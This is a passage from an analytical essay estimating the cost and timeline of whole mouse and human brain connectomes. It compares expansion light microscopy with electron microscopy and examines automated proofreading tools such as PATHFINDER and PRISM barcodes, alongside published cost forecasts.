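The same correction matters even more for a human brain. Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million of Wang's microscopes would take 34 years to image one, compared with 1,667 years for electron microscopes. At 16-fold expansion, the 34 years become about 1,500. They think a human connectome from expanded tissue might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, but they call this estimate highly uncertain and suggest exploring X-ray methods before anyone makes an enormous investment.

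Storage would be a minor cost here too. For the general stain, LICONN's voxels would fill a little over 200 petabytes, and the hard disks to hold them would cost about $2 million at 2023 prices.

Collins and colleagues consider electron microscopy the most reliable near-term route and recommend developing both it and light microscopy. Readers weighing their optimism about light microscopy should know that one of the three, Todd Huffman, works at E11 Bio. Another, Randal Koene, is at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation.

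### Problems with a whole brain

A mouse brain expanded 24-fold becomes almost seven litres of gel. *Expanding boundaries*, a 2024 guide for cell biologists, calls the size of the gels the technique's main new challenge. LICONN's lens can focus only 0.6 millimetres into the gel, which is less than 0.04 millimetres of the original tissue, so the sample has to be cut. According to Collins and colleagues, there was no established way to do this well. The materials that normally hold tissue steady for cutting may prevent it from expanding later, and an expanded gel is elastic and hard to cut cleanly.

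Tavakoli and colleagues have a partial answer. They image the top layer of the gel, then slice off most of it, leaving a thin strip. The next round of imaging includes this strip, so software can align the two rounds without a gap. They did this for 12 rounds, to a depth of 205 micrometres of original tissue, and could follow neurons from layer to layer. At that depth per round, a brain 10 millimetres thick would take about 600 rounds, while electron microscopy would need 250,000 slices. Wang's group removes the layers by dissolving a specially designed gel with ultraviolet light.

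Both techniques work within one piece of gel. The LICONN team cut thin slices of tissue before expanding them, and following fibres from one separately expanded slice to the next is harder. With slices 300 micrometres thick, a mouse brain would have more than 30 boundaries between slices, and a long fibre could cross many of them. Collins and colleagues think the main obstacle to mapping a mouse connectome with light microscopes is the lack of methods for cutting expanded tissue and reconstructing it across the cuts.

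Thicker slices would mean fewer boundaries, but the chemicals would have further to travel. Most expansion protocols are for samples no more than 100 micrometres thick, according to Glaser and colleagues. For 300-micrometre slices, Tavakoli and colleagues used ten times the concentration of anchoring chemicals and heated the samples for four hours. The images seemed as good as those from thin slices, but the team judged this by eye and did not repeat the full set of tracing tests.

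Glaser's group has expanded the thickest tissue, removing the water and fats from an entire mouse brain and expanding it in one piece. Edward Boyden of MIT, whose laboratory developed expansion microscopy and who was not involved in the work, said in The Transmitter's *Repurposed electronics lens spies neurons across entire mouse brain* that this went beyond earlier work on intact fly brains. But the brain expands only three- to fourfold, so whole-brain expansion and synaptic resolution have so far come from different experiments.

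Expansion also dims the sample. At 16-fold, any dye already in the tissue is spread through 4,096 times the volume. *Rapid lightsheet fluorescence imaging of whole Drosophila brains at nanoscale resolution* notes that this makes bleaching a greater danger. It can also force longer exposures, which would slow the light sheet down. LICONN reduces the problem by adding the general stain after the last expansion, when it can bind to the abundant proteins throughout the gel. Collins and colleagues also mention brighter dyes and chemical methods of amplifying the signal. No one has yet shown that these measures are enough at hundreds of millions of voxels a second.

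Distortion seems less serious. LICONN's expansion factor averaged 15.4 in four samples, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so two slices of the same brain could differ in size by 10% or more. But a connectome records which neurons connect, not their exact length, and software can rescale a slice that has swollen evenly. Tears and uneven swelling are worse because they can break fibres or push them out of line. The comparison with the green axons suggests such damage is rare over short distances, and spine density also matched earlier electron microscopy results. There is less evidence over longer distances, and Collins and colleagues warn that expansion can introduce long-range distortions.

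The largest gap is scale. A mouse brain has about 500,000 times the volume of LICONN's largest block, but only about 500 times that of the largest blocks imaged with electron microscopy. Tavakoli and colleagues expect extending the imaged area sideways to be fairly straightforward, and have already covered about one square millimetre with some 3,000 tiles. In 2024, E11 Bio planned to increase its image volume about tenfold each year. Growth at that rate from LICONN's largest block would reach a whole mouse brain in just under six years.

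Problems that are minor in a laboratory could become expensive in a facility that runs for years. For example, Tavakoli and colleagues found that expansion depends on the quality of one ingredient, sodium acrylate, which varies from batch to batch.

### The low estimates and who made them

Payne's 2024 roadmap for E11 Bio predicted that the cost of a mouse connectome could fall 100-fold within five years. Beyond that, Payne cited two earlier blog posts for what each additional brain might cost once somebody had paid for development and microscopes. One, Marblestone's *On whole-mammalian-brain connectomics* (2019), gave a figure in the tens of millions of dollars. The other was Sam Rodriques's *Optical Microscopy Provides a Path to a $10M Mouse Brain Connectome* (2023), whose full title adds the condition "if it eliminates proofreading".

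In 2025, Marblestone and Payne wrote in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that a connectome could soon cost closer to $30 million. Their essay, published by the think tank IFP, proposes a $150 million program to map five mammal brains, an average of $30 million each. Schons's 2026 essay gives two figures for a mouse brain. Near the start, it says one would cost $100 million and take about five years. Later, it says the first would cost "low hundreds of millions".

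| Date | Author | Estimate for a mouse brain | What it covers | Author's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Marblestone, as cited by Payne | Tens of millions of dollars | Each further brain, after development and microscopes | Co-founder of Convergent Research, which set up E11 Bio |
| 2023 | Rodriques, as cited by Payne | $10 million | Each further brain, with no proofreading | His laboratory helped develop E11 Bio's method |
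| 2024 | Payne | 100-fold reduction, to about $80–220 million, within five years | Imaging, processing and any remaining proofreading | Head of E11 Bio |
| 2025 | Marblestone and Payne | Near $30 million | Matches the average for five brains, including $50 million of equipment | As above, and proposing a program that would use the method |
| 2026 | Schons | $100 million in about five years | Not broken down | Project lead of the survey of the field; thanks Marblestone and Payne for their help |
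| 2026 | Schons, later in the same essay | Low hundreds of millions for the first, tens of millions for each further one | Equipment and operation, with proofreading largely automated | As above |

The dollar range for Payne's estimate is a hundredth of the electron microscopy budget. Asimov Press reports that E11 Bio expects a cost of $100 million, which is within that range.

Much of the spread in the table arises because the estimates cover different things. The figures of $10 million and tens of millions are marginal costs, so they do not conflict with a cost of $200 million for the first brain. Schons's "low hundreds of millions" fits the detailed budget of $180–340 million for a single brain. The $100 million figure falls below that range but would be reasonable as an average over ten brains. Schons's estimate still conflicts with the one in the IFP essay. Under Schons's budget, five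 brains would average $60–140 million each, and even the low end is twice what Marblestone and Payne expect.

These five opinions are also not independent. Marblestone, Rodriques and Payne all have ties to E11 Bio. Marblestone's involvement goes back to a proposal written with Desiree Dudley and Boyden, *What is the value of a scalable, accessible, molecularly annotated connectomics technology?*, for tools that would combine expansion of more than 20-fold with molecular barcodes. Schons has no such role, but the $100 million figure depends on three breakthroughs, one of which is E11 Bio's barcodes. The people who know a new method best are often the ones building it, so these ties are no reason to dismiss the numbers. The group has also produced working technology, and E11 Bio (2025) has published the full details of its barcoding method. But nobody outside this group seems to have made an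 equally low estimate.

By Payne's figures, the total also depends heavily on proofreading. If imaging costs a tenth as much as with electron microscopes, it comes to $30 million. Payne expects more efficient software to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper, and applying that to the whole $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images gives $8–80 million. Together these steps would cost $38–110 million. For the total to fall 100-fold, proofreading could then cost at most about $40 million in the low case and $180 million in the high case, down from $7 billion and $21 billion, a reduction of more than 99%. If software removed only 95% of the work, the rest would cost $350 million to $1 billion, several times as much as everything else combined.

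## Whether correction by hand can be eliminated

The high and low estimates for a mouse brain differ mainly over whether software can take over more than 99% of the proofreading. To reduce proofreading by hand, Google uses software that checks whether a reconstructed neuron has a believable shape, while E11 Bio labels the neurons before imaging so that software can tell them apart. Both methods have removed most errors in small samples, but nobody has yet tested either on a sample large enough to contain a long axon from end to end.

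### Why merges are worse than splits

A split leaves a loose end in the middle of the tissue, so a proofreader knows where to look for the missing piece. A merge is harder to find because it produces what looks like one complete neuron, and somebody has to notice that its shape is odd. For *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, a person examined every putative neuron for merges and marked points that belonged to different cells, so that software could cut between them. Tavakoli and colleagues reviewed all 18,667 axons in their tiny block for merges.

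Merges also do more damage than splits. A split removes a branch's synapses from its neuron, but a merge also assigns them to another neuron. *Automatic and accurate reconstruction of long-range axonal projections* notes that a single mistake can attach an entire branch to the wrong cell. Merges can also form chains, so if one joins neuron A to neuron B and another joins B to C, the software treats all three as a single cell. If merges join neurons at random, the theory of random networks predicts that beyond one merge for every two neurons, a single object starts to absorb a sizeable share of the brain.

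That limit is strict for a mouse because its neurons are long. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of fibre. If the figure is four kilometres and the rest of the brain is similar, the average neuron has nearly three centimetres of fibre, and the limit is about one merge per six centimetres of fibre. This is only a rough guide because real merges mostly join neighbours.

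Software that joins fragments more readily makes fewer splits but more merges. *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* describes a system tuned to keep merges rare, because proofreaders can repair splits more easily. For *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, an expert reviewed 500 neurons of one type and still found merges in six (1.2%). At that rate, 840,000 of a mouse's neurons would contain merges. In the songbird dataset, every class of axon that runs between regions was also fragmented.

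### Correction times and the meaning of "finished"

Zanichelli and colleagues assume an outsourced rate of $10 an hour, so the 40 hours of work on a complex mouse neuron cost $400. They say a laboratory using a reconstruction service may pay $500–1,000 per neuron. The budget that Payne adapted from Wellcome implies only $100–300 per neuron. The table applies the labour figures to 70 million neurons.

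| Labour figure | Hours per neuron | Cost per neuron | Whole mouse brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 100,000 person-years | 2.9 | $29 at $10 an hour | $2 billion |
| Wellcome as cited by Rieger and colleagues, 300,000 person-years | 8.6 | $86 at $10 an hour | $6 billion |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, complex neuron | 40 | $400 at $10 an hour | $28 billion |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, reconstruction service | 40 | $500–1,000 | $35–70 billion |

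Wages explain part of the disagreement. Payne's range implies a wage of $35–105 an hour, or $12–35 if the job takes 300,000 person-years. The hours per neuron also differ by a factor of up to 14, depending on which neurons the estimate covers and how thoroughly proofreaders correct them. The $1,000 price is typically for a pyramidal cell, which has a long, fine axon, so it overstates the cost of simpler neurons. It also covers mainly the branches near the cell body, so following the axon to its far end would cost more.

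No mammalian project has yet proofread all its neurons to the same standard. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports 1,046,656 edits to the reconstruction of the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex by September 2024. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) compares this total with about 1,500 proofread cells, which is roughly 700 edits per cell. Even those cells vary in completeness, because different research projects corrected what they needed.

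Proofreaders can also do just one of the two kinds of correction. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* distinguishes "cleaning" a neuron, or removing pieces that don't belong to it, from "extending" it by adding missing ones. Software can already do much of the cleaning. The program in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* looks for signs of a merge, such as a sudden change in a dendrite's width or an axon branch that doubles back towards the cell body, and removes everything beyond the error. That makes the neuron more accurate, but the removed pieces are then not assigned to any neuron.

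Fly projects also leave some errors uncorrected. *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome* uses the standard "backbone proofread", which, as the name suggests, covers a neuron's main structure rather than every small branch. Berg and colleagues considered it intractable to proofread everything in the male fly, so they aimed for a set share of the connections and had people examine stray fragments only if these had enough synapses.

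An emulation may need a stricter standard of proofreading than a census of cell types does. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares maps of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Two releases of the BANC connectome that differed in proofreading were 0.104 apart on the paper's measure of wiring distance, although two releases of the male fly's connectome were identical in this circuit. Such differences can be as large as those between individual flies, and they break models trained on the circuit. Accepting a rougher map can save a donor money, but it may cause problems later in modelling.

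### PATHFINDER: judging neurons by their shape

PATHFINDER, which researchers at Google and Janelia released in 2025, automates the check that people made in the fly project. In the process Rieger and colleagues describe, flood-filling networks first produce a cautious segmentation that leaves each neuron in many pieces. PATHFINDER then evaluates ways of joining the pieces. A neural network called SHAPE scores how plausible each candidate's shape is, using points sampled from its surface within spheres 10 micrometres in radius. Finally, the system searches for the best combination of joins. A stricter score threshold prevents false merges but leaves more splits.

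SHAPE was trained on 1,795 axons that people had already corrected in one volume of mouse cortex, imaged by electron microscopy with an ion beam. The positive examples were pieces of these axons, and the negative examples were pieces of different axons joined artificially. Another 263 corrected axons were kept for validation.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the automatic reconstruction with a version of the same volume that people had proofread. PATHFINDER made 0.79 split and merge errors per millimetre of axon, about a tenth of the previous best system's rate. Rieger and colleagues reduced this by 4.4%, to 0.76, by training SHAPE partly on computer-generated neuron shapes. Their generative model, MoGen, produced millions of badly merged shapes. These made up 10% of the negative examples, and larger shares worked less well.

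This is a big advance, but it would still leave much to correct by hand. At 0.76 errors per millimetre, a one-centimetre axon has 7.6 errors on average. If errors occur independently, about one such axon in 2,000 has none. The training and test axons came from the same volume, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on tissue with different staining or damage.

The widely quoted saving of 84-fold is a projection for a whole mouse brain. It compares the speed of proofreading after PATHFINDER with earlier estimates of the labour, not with a second team correcting the same tissue using older software. Rieger and colleagues apply it to 300,000 person-years, which they describe as the lower of Wellcome's estimates:

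300,000 / 84 ≈ 3,600 person-years

MoGen's 4.4% improvement then saves 157 person-years, which matches the figure in Januszewski and Rieger (2026), *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*. But 3,600 person-years is only a 28-fold reduction from the more familiar figure of 100,000. That much work would cost about $70 million at $10 an hour, or $540 million at the $150,000 a year that Schons assumes.

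Even the estimate of 3,600 person-years may be too low. With four kilometres of fibre per cubic millimetre, PATHFINDER would leave about 3 million errors in each cubic millimetre and 1.5 billion in a mouse brain. In 3,600 person-years, proofreaders would have about 16 seconds for each error. Past work on the mouse took 40 hours and 700 edits per neuron, or more than three minutes per edit. The projection holds only if corrections become much faster or the standard of accuracy is one under which most of the remaining errors don't matter. Both are possible, since software can take proofreaders straight to suspicious spots and many errors affect only a small branch of a neuron.

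The supply of corrected axons limits SHAPE's accuracy, so every new proofread volume should make the next one cheaper to correct. But in April 2026, Januszewski and Rieger still described human verification as the most time-consuming step.

### PRISM: giving each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, begins with injecting a living animal with a mixture of harmless viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 proteins. The proteins are versions of a green fluorescent protein, each with a different short tag attached, and they spread through the whole cell, including its fibres. Several viruses infect each neuron at random, so each neuron makes its own combination of proteins, called its protein barcode. Since each tag is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible combinations, including the one with no tags.

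Park and colleagues tested this in the mouse hippocampus. They expanded slices fivefold, stained them with antibodies that bind to particular tags, imaged them, and washed the antibodies out before the next round. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven rounds were enough to read the 18 tags and five synaptic proteins. The team restained one tag in every round to align the images. The volume was about 10 million cubic micrometres (0.01 cubic millimetres), which is ten times LICONN's largest block but less than a forty-thousandth of a mouse brain.

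Barcodes help at two stages. During segmentation, a network first averages out the noise in each neuron's barcode. The software then combines the barcodes with the usual information about shape, so it is less likely to merge two touching fibres that carry different barcodes. This alone quadrupled the distance traced before an error, compared with a grey-scale image of the same neurons. After segmentation, the software compares the average barcodes of nearby fragments and joins those that match, which brought the total gain to eightfold. The team also reconnected fibres across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres, which would be valuable if a section were lost.

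An eightfold gain removes roughly seven-eighths of the errors, well short of 99%. The gain was measured against a single fluorescent colour, not against PATHFINDER or the best electron microscopy, and only in neurons that had taken up the viruses, whereas a connectome needs every neuron. Payne and colleagues propose adding a general stain like LICONN's and software that analyses shape. But the gains from barcodes and shape might not multiply, because both methods would often catch the same errors.

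Barcodes can also cause errors, because the software can mistakenly merge two neurons that have the same barcode. It therefore compares only fragments that are close together. In the pilot, 80% of the cells had a barcode unique within the sample, and the team estimates that that brain contained about 100,000 different barcodes.

A whole mouse brain would need many more than 262,144 combinations of tags. If its neurons used those combinations evenly, about 270 neurons would share each one. Giving 99% of the neurons a unique combination would take about 7 billion evenly used combinations, which requires 33 tags. Payne and colleagues suggest using AI protein design to help double the number of tags, which would allow 69 billion combinations.

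But the combinations aren't equally common. Each tag appeared in only about 20% of cells, whereas 50% would give the most variety. If the tags are independent, two randomly chosen labelled neurons have about a one in 1,500 chance of sharing a barcode. With 36 tags at the same 20%, the chance falls to about one in 1.2 million, but the average neuron would still share its barcode with nearly 60 others in the brain. This may be good enough, since the software only compares neighbours.

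Reading the barcodes takes 23 separate images, but together they contain only about 15% as many voxels as one electron microscope scan, because each PRISM voxel covers about 150 times as much tissue as a typical electron microscopy voxel. Delivering the barcodes looks harder than reading them. The pilot used an injection into one region, while a connectome would need viruses to reach nearly every neuron in the brain. For a human brain, doctors would have to give the person gene therapy before death.

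### Progress on individual corrections

Other groups are training software on the decisions of past proofreaders. In 2025, general-purpose AI models could choose the right repair for a split 75–85% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but mostly struggled to identify merges. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) released more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly connectomes. According to the paper's abstract, a single model trained on them reached human-level accuracy for both kinds of error.

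This is the strongest sign so far that software could replace proofreaders entirely. In a whole brain, though, even a low error rate would leave many mistakes. A model that got 1% of 1.5 billion corrections wrong would leave 15 million errors. If a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, as is reportedly the case for the *ConnectomeBench2* model, people could review only the low-confidence answers.

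Such software saved labour in the male fly project. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on decisions by the project's proofreaders. The model could have achieved 90% of the value of one guided proofreading step with 20% of the effort. It also attached 200,000 stray fragments, which would have taken a person four years. Berg and colleagues automatically accepted its suggestions above a threshold chosen to keep the error rate near 3%. Four years is a modest saving next to the project's 44 person-years, though the software worked only on fragments that people would otherwise have ignored.

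Newer tools address parts of the problem. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4% cut in manual proofreading time, and *ContactCut* (2026) describes a method for undoing false merges. *SkNeXt enables topology-guided neuronal reconstruction from petabyte-scale microscopy data* (2026) describes a method that traces each neuron's skeleton first, then uses the corrected skeleton to guide the detailed reconstruction of separate blocks, which also reduces computing. But in September 2026 Januszewski and Jain wrote that even a fly brain still needed years of human effort to verify and annotate.

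### The mouse budget with less proofreading

The next table recalculates Payne's electron microscopy budget. The third column changes only the proofreading cost. The fourth adds the 10- to 100-fold saving on alignment and segmentation that Payne expects, and the last adds the tenfold saving on imaging. Each total is followed by its largest component.

| Cut in proofreading | Proofreading left | Other costs unchanged | Cheaper segmentation | Cheaper segmentation and imaging |
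|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $0.7–2.1 billion | $1.8–3.2 billion (segmentation or proofreading) | $1.0–2.5 billion (proofreading) | $0.7–2.2 billion (proofreading) |
| 80-fold | $90–260 million | $1.2–1.4 billion (segmentation) | $400–640 million (imaging) | $130–370 million (proofreading) |
| 1,000-fold | $7–21 million | $1.1 billion (segmentation) | $320–400 million (imaging) | $45–130 million (imaging or segmentation) |

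Cutting proofreading 80-fold lowers the total from as much as $22 billion to little more than $1 billion. Further cuts to proofreading save little until the other steps get cheaper too. With an 80-fold cut and savings on both other steps, the total is close to Schons's range for a first brain. The $30 million that Marblestone and Payne expect is below even the total in the bottom right corner, so it requires almost no proofreading as well as cheaper imaging or segmentation than Payne's own factors provide.

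### A test that would settle the matter

The decisive measurement is the number of errors per millimetre of axon, taken across many cubic millimetres of tissue and including axons at least a centimetre long. For 90% of one-centimetre axons to be free of errors, the rate would need to be about 0.01 per millimetre, roughly 70 times lower than PATHFINDER's. The test should count splits and merges separately, because an error rate that is tolerable for splits could ruin the map if the errors were merges. It should also record how long people take to correct the remaining errors to the standard required of the final map.

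Checking the result need not be expensive. If the software followed 30 one-centimetre axons without an error, researchers could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.01 per millimetre. They would need to know the axons' true paths, for example from a fluorescent label in a few neurons. Imaging enough tissue is the expensive part. The Harvard-led hippocampus project would cover enough volume, but a cube of 10 cubic millimetres is only about 2.2 millimetres across. A strip of the same volume, one millimetre wide and deep and 10 millimetres long, would be a better test if it followed a bundle of long axons.

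## How costs have fallen, and what that implies for a human brain

Nobody has run such a test, so hopes for cheap mammal connectomes rest partly on how far costs have fallen. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each reconstructed and checked neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome, in 2025 dollars, and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In their summary sheet, they project about $1 by 2030. At that price, reconstructing and checking the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $86 billion.

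### The cost-per-neuron curve

The historical part of the curve rests on three projects, which mapped a worm, a fly and a zebrafish larva, and the rest comes from expert estimates. Even the zebrafish figure is partly a forecast, because proofreading was still under way when the survey appeared. The table shows the total cost and the cost per cubic millimetre of tissue that each price implies. It also covers the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which cost $100 million according to Schons, including recordings of the neurons' activity.

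| Project | Cost per neuron | Implied total | Volume (mm³) | Cost per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | $16,500 | $5 million | 0.002 (whole body) | $2.5 billion |
| Adult fly, 2024 | $214 | $30 million | 0.04 | $750 million |
| Zebrafish larva, unfinished in 2025 | $100 | $10 million | 0.08 | $125 million |
| Piece of mouse cortex, mostly uncorrected | $830 | $100 million | 1 | $100 million |
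| Whole mouse, projected for 2030 | $1 | $70 million | 420–460 | $160,000 |

From the worm to the zebrafish, the cost per neuron fell 165-fold in 39 years, halving about every five years. To reach $1 by 2030, the cost would have to halve every nine months. At the historical pace, it would reach $1 in about 2060 and one cent in the mid-2090s.

So the projection seems to come from Schons's mouse budget and doesn't simply extend the trend. In that budget, each further brain costs $30–90 million, or $0.43–1.29 per neuron. Any doubt about the budget's assumption of very little proofreading therefore applies to the last point on the curve too, and the curve isn't separate evidence for the budget.

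The past fall in cost per neuron is also hard to interpret because the neurons differ so much in size and in how much proofreading they need. Better methods explain part of the drop from $16,500 to $100, but the mouse cortex, imaged with modern equipment, still cost $830 per neuron with most of the proofreading undone. Including that project would make the curve rise at the end. The cost per unit of volume fell only 20-fold from the worm to the zebrafish, and it would have to fall more than 600-fold from the mouse cortex to the projected whole mouse.

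The cost of imaging a neuron varies widely even within one human brain. According to Schons, 68 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. These are mostly tiny and tightly packed, while the other 18 billion occupy most of the brain's volume. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, compared with 120,000 in mouse cortex. Imaging a cortical neuron therefore costs roughly seven times as much in a human as in a mouse, although the average neuron across the whole brain costs only about twice as much.

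### What each price would buy

Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the following totals.

| Cost per neuron | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (typical for proofreading a rodent neuron) | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 (zebrafish larva) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 (projected for 2030) | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.10 | $7 million | $8.6 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

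To map a brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to be about $14 for a mouse and 1.2 cents for a human, which Schons rounds to $10 and one cent. At $10 an hour, one cent pays for less than four seconds of a proofreader's time, so people could look at only a tiny fraction of the human neurons.

Whether $1 per neuron would make a human connectome affordable depends on who is paying. That projected price would just meet the $100 billion budget threshold for a human brain in the summary sheet, but the version of the graph in Schons's essay has thresholds of $1 billion and $10 billion. Schons considers a human connectome at ten cents per neuron comparable in cost to past megaprojects such as the Human Genome Project and the James Webb telescope, which he puts at around $10 billion each. In the summary sheet's list of possible projects, $1 billion buys only "partial human connectomes".

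### How earlier forecasts have fared

A 2013 analysis of the economics of connectomics estimated that imaging a mouse brain with electron microscopes could cost less than $100 million, but warned that the cost of tracing the axons was hard to predict. Another of the three mapping methods it priced would use light microscopes to read combinations of molecular labels at each synapse. The labels would identify the two connected cells without anyone tracing the axons between them, and this method could cost less than $10 million.

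The third route would map connections by sequencing, without microscopes. Each neuron would carry its own DNA or RNA sequence and exchange copies with its partners across synapses. Researchers would extract the paired sequences from the tissue and read them in bulk, with each pair recording one connection. The estimated cost was $100,000 to $1 million for a whole mouse brain and a tenth of that for the cortex. Cheaper sequencing might eventually bring the cortex down to $1,000.

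Thirteen years later, none of the three has produced a mouse connectome. Wellcome's 2023 figure for electron microscope imaging was about three times the first estimate, a fairly small miss, and the warning about tracing proved right. Rodriques's 2023 estimate for the optical method was still $10 million, again on the condition that nobody had to proofread. All these estimates were for methods that might work, and none came with a date, so the lack of a connectome doesn't refute them. But the optical price has stayed at $10 million for a decade while the method remains in development, so a donor can't infer much from it about when they could buy a connectome.

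Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to forecast the date of the first human emulation. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for its uncertain inputs, calculates the result and repeats the process many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. In each, emulation arrived once three things were available:

- **Computing.** The model drew a level of biological detail, centred on the electrical behaviour of neurons, and calculated the computing power it required. It then drew a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, and found when that budget would buy enough power on a curve fitted to past prices.
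- **Scanning.** Serious work on brain-scale scanning would start at a random time in the next 30 years. It would then take about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10, by analogy with the effort to sequence the human genome.
- **Neuroscience.** Learning to turn the scan into a running model would begin at the same time, but its duration was much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

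In each scenario, the emulation date was the latest of the three dates. Among scenarios where emulation arrived at all, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040. Computing arrived last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. When Sandberg used another set of historical computer prices, the median moved only to 2059, but the chance of emulation before 2040 rose to 10%. Computing was the last step in 32% of scenarios and never became good enough in 51%, up from 20%. Sandberg described the inputs as mostly personal guesses and advised taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt".

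The model's most important omission for a donor is the cost of scanning. Its assumptions imply a successful human scan in about 2041 on average, whatever the scan costs. If scanning had the same $1 billion ceiling as computing, it would have to cost about one cent per neuron, a price the historical trend reaches half a century later. The model's emphasis on computing also looks out of date. In 2024, a team in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, though at 1/120 of real speed, and Zanichelli and colleagues now consider data the main barrier. The model's predicted dates are still too far off to check.

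In 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that it was "not crazy to hope for" whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s, if all went well. A software engineer from a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that even a mouse connectome in about a decade was "somewhat optimistic", and that whole primate brains might be feasible in the next few decades. The engineer said imaging was one barrier and proofreading was the greatest. Byrnes answered that his timeline was a hope, not an expectation, and that it depended on new technology such as E11 Bio's barcodes.

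By late 2026, the engineer's dates look much better. Work on tissue and microscopes has moved more slowly than the optimists hoped. No one has yet scanned even a whole mouse brain, so a primate connectome within three years would need a sudden leap in both imaging and funding. But the engineer's main reason has weakened, because software has improved faster than the sceptics expected. In 2023, human proofreading was "absolutely necessary", but software can now match human accuracy on many individual corrections. Segmentation has also become more than a hundred times faster since 2022.

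### How many microscopes a human brain would need

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* starts from 20 electron microscopes scanning a mouse brain in four years, or 80 microscope-years. This figure is a calculation, although the essay's wording suggests that somebody has done the scan. It assumes voxels of 10 nanometres a side and a speed of 200 million voxels a second, the top of the essay's range. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years at that speed, or 380,000 at half that speed.

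Collins and colleagues provide a check based on published instruments. The next table converts the figures into the purchase price of enough microscopes for a five-year scan. As for the mouse, it adjusts two of Collins and colleagues' results to allow for the beam-bending microscope's downtime and for 16-fold expansion with Wang's microscope.

| Method | Microscope-years | Price per microscope | Microscopes for a five-year scan | Purchase cost |
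|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron, generic estimate in the essay | 190,000 | $0.5–10 million | 38,000 | $19–380 billion |
| Electron, beam-bending (Zheng) | 490,000 | $500,000 | 97,000 | $49 billion |
| Electron, transmission (Yin) | 3.6 million | $250,000 | 720,000 | $180 billion |
| Electron, 61-beam (Shapson-Coe) | 1.05 million | $4 million | 210,000 | $840 billion |
| Light, LICONN as demonstrated | 900,000 | $200,000–500,000 | 180,000 | $36–90 billion |
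| Light, Wang at 16-fold expansion | 510,000 | $300,000 | 102,000 | $31 billion |
| Light, Chakraborty at 24-fold | 545,000 | $120,000 | 109,000 | $13 billion |
| Light, Prince at 24-fold | 373,000 | $104,000 | 75,000 | $8 billion |
| Light, LICONN images at ExA-SPIM's speed | 16,000 | $175,000–250,000 | 3,200 | $0.6–0.8 billion |

The essay's estimate for electron microscopy, on the order of $100 billion, is reasonable for the machines. It allows for maintenance that, over three to five years, costs about as much as buying them. Collins and colleagues calculate that cutting the tissue would take 200 automated slicing machines more than 11 years, even with wider knives than the ones now in common use.

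Light microscopy appears to save less money than the headline figures suggest. LICONN is the only light microscopy method in the table that has traced neurons densely, and its microscopes would cost $36–90 billion, about as much as the best electron microscopes. The designs by Chakraborty and Prince would be several times cheaper, but nobody has tried either on tissue expanded 24-fold. The only estimate below $1 billion combines the image quality of one instrument with the speed of another.

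Schons uses a different method to reach about $100 billion for the first human map. He multiplies the cost of a first mouse connectome, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, by 1,000. The same method gives tens of billions for each later map. He assumes that software does the proofreading but that microscopes and storage cost what they do now. His factor of 1,000 is close to the ratio of neurons between the two brains, about 1,200, but imaging, storage and segmentation costs depend on volume, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Multiplying the $30–90 million for a further mouse brain by 2,400 gives $72–216 billion for a further human one. Schons's figure for later maps therefore already depends on cheaper equipment or computing.

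### Rebuilding the $4 billion estimate

The lowest human estimate, "O($4B)" in the essay's notation, means only that the cost is of that order. It starts from the 900,000 microscope-years that LICONN would need and divides by 56, the ratio of ExA-SPIM's voxel rate to LICONN's. The result is about 16,000 microscope-years. To finish in one year, a project would have to buy 16,000 microscopes:

16,000 × $175,000 = $2.8 billion

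16,000 × $250,000 = $4.0 billion

So the whole estimate is roughly the price of the microscopes. Spreading the scan over four years would require only 4,000 microscopes, costing $0.7–1 billion. This explains the same essay's estimate elsewhere of about $1 billion for a human scan over three to five years.

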